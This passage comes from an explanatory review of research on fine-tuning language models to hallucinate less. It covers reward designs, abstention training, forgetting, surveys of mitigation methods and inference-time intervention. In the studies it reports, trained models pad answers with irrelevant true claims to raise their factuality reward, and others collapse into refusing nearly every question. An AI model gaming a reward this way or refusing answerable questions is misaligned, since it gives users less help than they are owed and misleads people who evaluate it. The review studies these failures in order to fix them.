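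The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer at once, along with excerpts from up to ten web pages. The researchers collected these pages in advance by searching Google with a reference response to each prompt. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI models, so an earlier chatbot's answer apparently helped determine which evidence was available.

Looking for contradictions is more lenient than looking for support. If none of the stored pages mentioned how Curie discovered radium, the sentence about Rutherford would pass. FActScore would count it as unsupported, and so would Wu and colleagues' workers. An answer of "I don't know" also earns 1 because it contradicts nothing. The penalty for drifting from the original model has to keep the model from always giving that reply or a nearly empty answer.

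The reward worked well even when the test required retrieved documents to support each claim. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims from long answers, and GPT-4.1-mini checked them against the documents. The table gives the share of claims that failed this check for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from 2025. WildHallucinations asks about things that came up in real conversations with chatbots.

| Qwen3-8B | Biographies | WildHallucinations |
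|---|---|---|
| Before | 76.2% | 47.6% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% |
| Online, contradiction reward | 45.8% | 29.2% |

Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model stopped writing was wrong. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions when the model could reply "I don't know", while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

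Unlike Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, these researchers found online training much better than DPO at reducing errors. They also got the best results with a verdict on the whole answer, which shows that a coarse reward can work when the model keeps producing new answers for comparison. The results don't show that locating errors is useless, because neither group tested rewards attached to single sentences, which Wu and colleagues had tested earlier. The VeriScore reward counts individual claims, but any mistakes in extracting and checking those claims carry over into the reward.

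#### Rewarding "I don't know" less than a right answer

For short questions there is no sentence to locate, and the main problem is whether to answer at all. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, guessing pays on average only if the model is right more than half the time.

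In GRPO, the effect of abstaining depends on the other sampled answers. Suppose a model is asked who discovered radium with Marie Curie, and it answers "Rutherford" once and abstains once. The rewards are −1 and 0, so abstaining has an advantage of +1 and becomes more likely. If the other answer is "Pierre Curie", the rewards are +1 and 0, so abstaining has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. A simpler reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer would score abstaining and "Rutherford" equally, so training would not favor abstaining over the wrong answer.

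Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages each. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compared the answers with the dataset's reference answers, which it was told to assume were always correct. The table gives the results on CRAG's test questions, with selective risk calculated from the other columns.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
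|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 39.6% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.5% |

Both kinds of training gave the model more correct answers, but only TruthRL taught it when to abstain. The second and third rows allow a rough estimate of how well it did so. If the TruthRL model would have given the same answers as the second-row model except where it abstained, it withheld 20.1 points of wrong answers and 3.7 points of right ones. About 84% of the withheld answers would then have been wrong, compared with 40% if it had abstained at random.

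The improvement carried over to three question sets not used in training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 14.9% and correct ones rose from 44.6% to 52.3%. When the model had no retrieved documents, correct answers across the four sets fell on average from 32.1% to 31.0%, while wrong ones fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

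Two other language models gave similar scores when they judged the same CRAG answers. But when Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule during training, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. The rule presumably rejected correct answers worded differently from the reference, so nearly every attempt to answer earned −1.

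## Side effects of fine-tuning for factuality

When fine-tuning leaves a model abstaining on 96% of questions, the failure is obvious. Other side effects are harder to spot because the target score can rise while answers become vaguer or less relevant to the question. Some training that seems certain to help, such as showing the model more true statements, can even increase hallucination.

### Learning facts the model did not know

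Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on new facts affects PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023. They took questions from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and first sorted them by how well the model could already answer them. To do this, they gave the model each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, and for each set collected the greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

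| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts. Leaving those facts out of the training set made almost no difference to the peak. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the unknown facts, but its test accuracy had fallen. When half the training facts were unknown, it fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%. The model always answered, so its share of wrong answers rose by the same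 amount.

A linear formula fitted the results across all the training sets well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the training examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers the score by about 4.2 points.

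Some of the lost accuracy was on facts the model had known well. A version trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training, but by less (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns to give answers that its own knowledge does not support.

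Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found direct evidence of such a habit in Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions. For familiar questions, the right option was equally often A, B, C or D, but for unfamiliar ones it was always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model then split its predictions about evenly between B and C. Because it could not work out the answers, it had learned what answers to such questions usually look like. Similarly, a model trained on confident biographies of people it knows nothing about learns to write confident biographies of other people it doesn't know.

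When Kang and colleagues changed the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", the model declined more often as questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, its refusals no longer depended on familiarity. The labels therefore have to match the gaps in the particular model's knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. The model then answered 58.7% of questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. Right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. If the remaining answers were otherwise unchanged, about 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 57% if the model had withheld answers at random. Accuracy was still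 61.8% after 50 passes through the training data, so the relabelling also prevented the later decline.

#### Training on the model's own answers

Relabelling is harder for long answers because someone would have to write a version that omits exactly what the model does not know. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tried a plausible shortcut. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies using retrieved passages, which made the biographies more accurate, and then trained the same model to write such biographies without the passages.

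| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before fine-tuning, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the retrieval-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-based biographies to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

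The better biographies made the model worse, and preference training on them was disastrous, much as in Gu and colleagues' test with reference documents.

FLAME trains the model on its own answers when an instruction calls for facts and on human answers for other instructions, such as requests for stories. It then runs DPO with separate preference pairs for factuality and for following instructions. On Llama 2 70B, FLAME reduced wrong claims per biography from 35.0 with standard training to 28.5, and raised correct claims from 24.6 to 25.9. Its answers to general instructions won 51.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, so the method did not seem to reduce helpfulness.

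That last claim did not hold up when Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the 70B models for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. The retrained models had a FActScore of 54.2, above the published 47.9, but a win rate of only 37.7%. The team had to replace the unreleased reward models and the retired judge, which may explain some of the difference.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FLAME and four other factuality methods and scored all five in the same way. None brought a substantial gain. Web searches supported 33.8% of the claims in biographies the model wrote after FLAME training, compared with 35.1% before it. The training runs were smaller than the original ones, and each method was run only once. The model may also have had less room to improve, since Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 had already matched its instruction data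 to what the model knew.

#### Forgetting as well as guessing

Newer models still lose facts when they learn new ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. On the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed near 96% when the training set contained only known facts.

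Developers can limit the drop in accuracy in two ways. They can update only the attention layers when they don't need the model to learn the new facts. This kept accuracy at 93.1%, while the model learned just 1% of the new facts. When the model does need to learn them, developers can use self-distillation, which penalizes it for moving away from the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, saved after one pass over known facts. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 15 points to about 2.

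Training on ordinary instruction data did less harm. Training on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, accuracy rose to 85.2% instead, and the model followed instructions at least as well as after standard training.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places. Some had names like "Bergadena", and others had codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". Ten thousand facts about the name-like places cost 10.3 points of accuracy on real ones, while the same number about codes cost 2.1. With a million facts, the losses were 39 points and at most 4. They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which learning a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

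$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The last factor measures how similar the internal representations $k$ of the two subjects are. The factor before it measures how closely $y$ resembles the new answer $a$, using each answer's output direction $u$ and the average direction $\bar{u}$ that the model currently predicts. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Teaching it a fact about a code has little effect on its other answers, because the code resembles no real city.

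Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of guessing should have appeared with codes too. Their argument isn't conclusive, because a model could learn to guess only about subjects that look like codes. The two explanations also cover different errors. Interference can explain why a model loses facts it knew, while Kang and colleagues explain how it responds to questions it could never answer.

### Shorter, vaguer and off-topic answers

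Factuality rewards can also change what an answer contains. When asked for the premise of the film *The Whales of August*, a model that Kang and colleagues had fine-tuned in the ordinary way named a town, two characters and the actresses who play them. After reinforcement learning for factuality, it wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

Leaving out detail is reasonable if most of it would have been false, as was apparently the case in the experiment. The researchers scored answers with a reward model trained on answers from the same base model. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give low scores to answers about such subjects. The share of true claims in plot summaries rose from 45% to 80%, and the number of true claims per summary did not fall. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers overrated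 claims about unfamiliar subjects, and the share of true claims reached only 54% when it was used.

Fine-tuning for factuality did have drawbacks in other experiments. When Lin, Gao and colleagues ran DPO on Llama 2 70B with factuality pairs only, wrong claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 23.9, but correct ones also fell, from 21.1 to 19.8. The judge preferred this model's answers to those of the standard model in only 40.8% of comparisons. DPO for instruction-following alone made biographies 22% longer, adding 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones.

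Chen, Kulikov and colleagues varied the parts of the reward they used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that rewarding each supported claim does not solve the problem. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
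| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison with the original answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the least popular answers. The model had padded them with true but irrelevant statements. In an early run, when asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Comparing each answer with the original model's discouraged this padding but lowered precision by a few points.

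Amatya and colleagues could not confirm that the repair works, but they trained for only a tenth of the published number of steps. In their first run, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Even with the comparison included, 36% of biographies contained true claims that did not address the prompt. Such claims were about as common with other methods that produced long answers, so the reward may not have caused them, but answers that contained more of them did receive higher rewards.

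#### Rewarding each part of a description

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning for factuality can make models say less comes from models that describe images. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several methods that give a single score to a whole description. The descriptions became more faithful, but the number of facts in a detailed description fell from 41.6 to 31.7 with GRPO and to 24.3 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

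Their remedy scores each sub-sentence separately:

$$r = \begin{cases} -r_h\,\lambda_h(n_{\text{hal}}) & \text{if it names an absent object} \\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if it names no object} \\ r_g\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{new}}) + r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_{\text{hal}}$, $n_{\text{new}}$ and $n_{\text{rep}}$ count absent objects, newly mentioned real ones and repeated real ones. The $\lambda$ functions rise with these counts, and the other symbols are fixed weights. Mentioning a single absent object cancels any credit for the rest of that sub-sentence but doesn't affect the next sub-sentence. Empty phrases receive a small penalty, so a model can't avoid penalties by saying nothing of substance. To check the objects, Long and colleagues labelled 5,000 images for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object.

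By those labels, the share of named objects that were absent from the image fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, and coverage of the objects that were present rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. On AMBER, an outside benchmark, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2% but the hallucination rate barely moved, from 4.9% to 4.8%, so the model mainly learned to mention more objects without making more mistakes.

They also tried giving each description a single score that rewarded both faithfulness and coverage. Coverage rose, but so did hallucination, to 17%. This comparison suggests that locating the errors matters, which the online experiments on text had left open. However, the comparison covers only visible objects, and nobody can label the truth of every possible biography in advance.

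### Declining too rarely and too often

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only correct solutions to solvable problems, so a model earns nothing for declining to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect with mathematics problems that lack information needed to solve them. In one, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the problem gives only the average of the rest. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

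Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% afterward. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those.

| | Refused, unanswerable mathematics | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Right, GSM8K | Right, AMC 2023 |
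|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, usual training | 8% | 9% | 90% | 57% |
| With 10% unanswerable problems | 85% | 99% | 85% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, usual training | 0% | 1% | 83% | 15% |
| With 10% unanswerable problems | 79% | 70% | 79% | 12% |

The repair clearly restores refusals but moderately reduces accuracy. The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks because the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, and the answerable tests were all mathematics. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Some of the training problems may also have taught needless refusal, since about 13% of the edits checked by hand had not worked as intended.

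Later work supports the main finding. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were built on. Abstention was 24% worse on average in the reasoning models, though *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this figure is based on only these two pairs. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but lowered its abstention further. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in seven reasoning models, which wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. The paper proposes rewarding shorter reasoning.

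The models often seem to have the information they need to decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that they register internally whether a problem is solvable but do not act on it. Both *AbstentionBench* and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) found that a reminder in the prompt helps. *AbstentionOPSD* uses a single unlabelled prompt to train a model to behave as it would with the reminder, even when the reminder is absent.

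#### When refusing pays too well

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can easily make it decline too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents, models that look things up before answering, with a fixed reward for refusing. With a reward of just 0.05, agents refused to answer 99.9% of questions when reinforcement learning started from scratch.

The GRPO formula may explain why such a small reward can do this. Suppose three sampled answers are wrong and get a reward of 0, and a fourth is a refusal and gets 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the refusal an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would get for a reward of 0.5. If a model seldom answers correctly early in training, any reward for refusing, however small, therefore pushes it strongly towards refusing.

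KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues retested, gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing scores higher on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Training collapsed into refusals whenever they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the initial supervised stage. The model trained by KnowRL's developers improved from 2.0 to 5.7 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but it declined most of the questions, and the score excluded those refusals.

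Fine-tuning can also reduce refusals on a test where the model is usually wrong and increase them on one where it is right far more often. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with their version of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method. On SimpleQA, abstention fell from 81.2% before training to 41.4% after, while correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2% of all questions and wrong ones from 15.4% to 53.4%. On TruthfulQA, abstention rose from 10.8% to 36.8% and correct answers fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from the supervised stage, before reinforcement learning began.

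### What to ask for

Before accepting that a fine-tuning method reduces hallucination, a reader should look for these measurements, taken before and after training:

- **Supported and unsupported claims per answer, with empty answers reported separately.** One method in Amatya and colleagues' comparison, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies while making 0.6 claims in each. On general factual instructions its precision was 10.1% or 78.1%, depending on whether answers without claims counted as zero.
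- **The share of claims that address the question, and a comparison of helpfulness.** Removing off-topic claims lowered precision on those instructions by 11 to 15 points. Human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals, so the true drop is probably smaller.
- **Refusals on answerable and unanswerable questions about the same subjects.** *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses such pairs to measure both kinds of mistake together.
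- **Accuracy on facts the model knew before training**, including facts unrelated to the training data.
- **Results from a judge and a source that played no part in training.** Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and it changed their ranking.

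## What surveys of mitigation methods establish

Few readers have time to run those checks on dozens of papers, so most rely on literature surveys. A survey can describe which methods exist and how they work, and it can compare methods that the same researchers tested on the same questions. But surveys in this field can hardly ever show how much a type of method reduces hallucination on average, which is what readers usually want to know.

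In medicine, reviewers answer that kind of question by pooling results. If study $i$ measured an effect $d_i$ with sampling variance $v_i$, the simplest pooled estimate is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i}$$

so the more precise studies count for more. The effects must measure the same thing, and the reviewer must know each variance. Papers on hallucination often use different tasks and scores, and many report a single run.

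Even when the scores are comparable, an average can mislead someone choosing a method for a particular model. In the ActLCD tests on five models, DoLa scored an average of 7.0 points higher than greedy decoding, but its results ranged from 7.7 points lower on one model to 13.9 points higher on another.

### The main reviews since 2023

Ji and colleagues published an early and influential survey in 2023. According to Alansari and Luqman, it covered hallucination one writing task at a time, with the remedies and measures used in each. A 2024 survey by Tonmoy and colleagues sorted remedies by technique: prompting, retrieval, self-refinement and decoding. Later surveys have mostly added finer categories. Alansari and Luqman compare surveys on eight criteria, and only their own survey meets all eight.

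The surveys conclude that no single method eliminates hallucination and that combining methods is the most promising approach. The first claim is safe, since nobody has reported a method that does. The second needs tests of combined methods, and few studies have tested decoding and fine-tuning together. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, adding DoLa to a fine-tuned model improved results in three of four cases and worsened them in the fourth.

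In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang and colleagues consider decoding methods easy to deploy wherever token probabilities are available. They doubt that adding "I don't know" answers to the training data is a good remedy, because models don't carry the habit over well to new kinds of question and the answers reflect the annotators' gaps in knowledge rather than the model's. The second objection applies to refusals that people write without testing the model. Gekhman and colleagues avoided it by testing the model first and relabelling only the questions it could not answer.

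Zhang and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning, which lets the model explore the limits of its own knowledge, though they warn that it can make models too cautious. As an example they reprint a set of rewards that John Schulman, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2023:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct and confident | +1 |
| Correct but hedged | +0.5 |
| Uninformative, such as "I don't know" | 0 |
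| Wrong but hedged | −2 |
| Wrong and confident | −4 |

These rewards would not encourage models to express uncertainty by hedging, although encouraging models to express uncertainty is one stated aim. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a confident answer has an expected reward of $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$. A hedged answer has an expected reward of $0.5p - 2(1-p) = 2.5p - 2$, which is half as much. The confident answer has the highest expected reward when $p$ is above 0.8, and "I don't know" has the highest when $p$ is below 0.8. Training a model to maximise this reward would therefore teach it when to abstain but would not encourage it to hedge.

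*Beyond Tokens*, the 2026 survey of decoding methods, presents decoding as an effective remedy for hallucination, but its discussion of open problems is more guarded. It notes that contrastive methods depend heavily on the choice of examples or layers, that DoLa needs a validation set for each task, and that contrast sometimes makes the text worse. Yet it also describes VCD, which contrasts an image with a noisy copy, as ensuring visual grounding. VCD was designed to do this, but tests by Yin, Bendre and their colleagues found no sign that it does so on LLaVA. A description like this therefore does not show that a method works.

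Surveys can also contradict each other on basic points. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling among the causes of hallucination, because an early mistake carries over into later text. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which nucleus sampling, which is more random, produced less factual text than greedy decoding. The experiment is better evidence, and it agrees with the caption tests described earlier. Early mistakes also carry over under random sampling, which adds more chances to make them.

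### Thirty papers and a table of unlike results

Lamba and colleagues followed a more formal procedure than most surveys. They searched four databases for work published between 2020 and 2025 and found 157 articles, which they cut to 112 after reading titles and abstracts. They then dropped seven duplicates, five papers because of their language and 58 because they could not get the full text. They kept 30 of the remaining 42.

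The 58 missing papers are more than half of those that passed the first screening and nearly twice the number in the final set. One of the four databases was arXiv, where every paper is free, so most of the missing papers were presumably behind paywalls. The survey doesn't show whether their results were better or worse. Lamba and colleagues acknowledge that their selection is narrow and call it a focused synthesis, not an exhaustive catalogue.

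A small selection could still support a good comparison if the papers had measured similar things. The survey offers "quantitative comparisons of effectiveness and computational cost" in two tables, one for mitigation and one for prevention. Together they have 21 rows, each with one technique, one cited paper and its main result. These are some of the rows:

| Technique | Result listed | What it measures |
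|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 56.8 on TriviaQA, among others | Answers that match the reference, with no baseline given |
| Confidence calibration | Error falls from 2.54 to 1.14 | Gap between confidence and accuracy on classification tasks |
| Fact-checking | 93.42 | How well a program detects errors, not how many it prevents |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 71% win rate, 88% harmless | Which answers a judge prefers, and whether they are harmless |
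| Adversarial training | 89.3% accuracy | Recognition of deliberately altered images |
| Controlled decoding | +14.3% on FactKB | Agreement between a summary and its article |
| Intervention | +32.6 points on TruthfulQA | Truthfulness multiplied by informativeness |

These numbers cannot be meaningfully ranked. Two of the rows, on adversarial training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, concern papers from 2017, before the period of the search, and neither paper tested a language model. The reinforcement learning row gives no figure, and its source trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots.

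The rows also use different units. The row on controlled decoding refers to Shi and colleagues' context-aware decoding (CAD), which raised the FactKB score on news articles by 11.0 points, or 14.3% of the starting value. The row on intervention gives its gain in points. As a percentage of the starting value, that gain would be about 100%, because the score rose from 32.5 to 65.1.

The row on controlled decoding also lists exact-match gains of "up to 2.9×" for CAD. This figure corresponds to NQ-Swap, a test in which a model scores by repeating false names planted in a document. The table presents this gain in faithfulness to the document as evidence of preventing hallucination, without specifying which kind.

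A survey's descriptions of methods can be unreliable too. Lamba and colleagues write that DoLa compares layers and chooses the most consistent response, but DoLa favors tokens whose probability rises from one layer to another. Their survey is a useful guide to what researchers have tried, and its tables usually lead to the original papers, but it doesn't establish which technique works best.

### A review that declines to pool

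Huang's review, completed in November 2026, covers 116 works on methods that act while a model is in use. Of these, 44 are core methods, which don't change the model's weights and need no specially trained component. Thirty-two of the core methods use existing parts as they are, and the other 12 need some labelled or sample data to set a threshold, a direction or a choice of layers.

The count of works by type is as follows. Supporting works include benchmarks and other surveys.

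| What the method changes | Works |
|---|---|
| Evidence given to the model | 11 |
| Token scores, including contrastive decoding | 23 |
| Internal activations | 48 |
| Claims in a finished draft | 5 |
| The decision to answer | 3 |
| Supporting works | 26 |

Huang warns against treating these numbers as representative of the field. The review deliberately concentrates on editing activations, and 29 of the 48 works on this method date from 2026. Only three works concern the decision whether to answer, although the results on abstention in earlier sections suggest that this decision matters a great deal. Fine-tuning is outside the core selection, so the review contains little about how well it works.

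Huang also discloses that the search log did not capture every initial hit, so the review gives no screening counts and no estimate of how many relevant papers it missed. Huang checked the passages relevant to each work's role but did not read every work to the same depth. Lamba and colleagues were more transparent about screening, since they report how many papers they dropped at each stage, but Huang was more careful with the results. Huang states that differences in tasks, model versions, evidence and definitions of outcomes rule out a pooled effect size, and compares numbers only within a single study.

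Surveys can help readers choose between methods by presenting fair comparisons, in which the methods take the same test and are judged on more than one measure. One such comparison tested RARR and EFEC, two programs that revise drafts, on the same 150 passages with the same retrieved evidence. On answers to Natural Questions, EFEC raised the score for how well sources supported the text by 12.9 points, and RARR raised it by 8.0. But human judges found that EFEC had preserved the original meaning of only 16.0% of the passages, against 90.0% for RARR. EFEC would seem the better editor on the support score alone, but the results for meaning make RARR the likely choice.

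Elsewhere Huang presents three results together to show that they cannot be ranked. The first is DoLa's mixed result on LLaMA-33B. The second is from FreshPrompt, which puts search results in the prompt. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions about recent facts by 47.0 points under strict marking, or 31.4 points when marking focused on the main answer. The third is for inference-time intervention, the method in the last row of the table from Lamba and colleagues' survey, and Huang's figure for it is much lower than theirs.

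### One method, two gains

Inference-time intervention (ITI) edits the model's activations, the intermediate numbers from which the model computes its logits, and leaves the rule for picking tokens unchanged. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* after they found that a simple classifier using LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model itself gave true answers.

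The researchers first turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran the pairs through the model and recorded the activations of every attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For each head, they trained a classifier to predict the label from its activations. Many classifiers did no better than chance, but the best was right on 83.3% of the pairs it was not trained on.

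ITI acts only on the best heads, 48 in their experiments. For each one, Li and colleagues averaged the activations for true answers and the activations for false answers. The direction $\theta$ points from the false average to the true one. While the model writes, ITI shifts the head's output $x$ at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The shift is the same for every question, so it takes almost no extra computing time. Developers can also build it into the model by changing a few of its weights.

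Lamba and colleagues list a gain of 32.6 points on TruthfulQA. Huang reports a rise from 30.5 to 42.3, a gain of 11.8. Both figures are in the original paper:

| Model | Truth × informativeness | Truth alone | Cross-entropy on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 2.16 → 2.41 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

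The two surveys report results for different models. Lamba and colleagues took the figure for Alpaca, which, like Vicuna, is a version of LLaMA-7B that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They don't name Alpaca in their row, and they credit the result to *Self-Checker*, an unrelated fact-checking system, so a reader who followed the reference would not find the result. Li and colleagues tested all three models the same way. They found the directions on one half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

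The last column measures the damage to ordinary text prediction as a rise in cross-entropy, the average penalty that pretraining reduces. With natural logarithms, an increase of 0.25 means that LLaMA-7B typically gave the actual next token about 22% less probability. The reduction was about 30% for Alpaca and about 52% for Vicuna. The larger gains on TruthfulQA therefore came with greater damage to text prediction. Lamba and colleagues' table omits this damage and lists only a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

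That trade-off is clearest for Vicuna, whose informativeness (the first score divided by the second) fell from about 93% to 84%. For Alpaca it hardly changed, from about 99% to 98%, so Alpaca's gain did not come from evasive answers. Li and colleagues found that increasing the strength $\alpha$ eventually makes the model answer "I have no comment" too often. They suggest that users choose $\alpha$ by trial and error, with a higher value for those who are extremely cautious about false replies. This would let users control only how strongly the model is pushed towards what the labels in TruthfulQA count as true.

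Both surveys compare ITI with the unmodified model. The original paper includes stronger comparisons, in which every method could use 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. On LLaMA-7B, ITI scored 43.5 and ordinary fine-tuning 36.1, but putting sample questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5. Adding ITI to that prompt raised the score to 51.4, a gain of about two points over the prompt alone.

Li and colleagues also ran a kind of control that many papers on contrastive decoding lack. Shifting the activations in a random direction gave a score of 31.2, barely above the 30.5 without any shift, so the gain depends on the direction. They then applied the directions from TruthfulQA unchanged to other multiple-choice tests. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. These modest gains are better evidence of a general effect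 than the 32.6-point gain on TruthfulQA, because the training examples came from a different benchmark.

Other surveys describe ITI differently. Zhang and colleagues call its improvement on TruthfulQA substantial, while *Beyond Tokens* says that the method generalises poorly. All four accounts are defensible, so a reader who needs a number should consult the original paper.

### From small models to current ones

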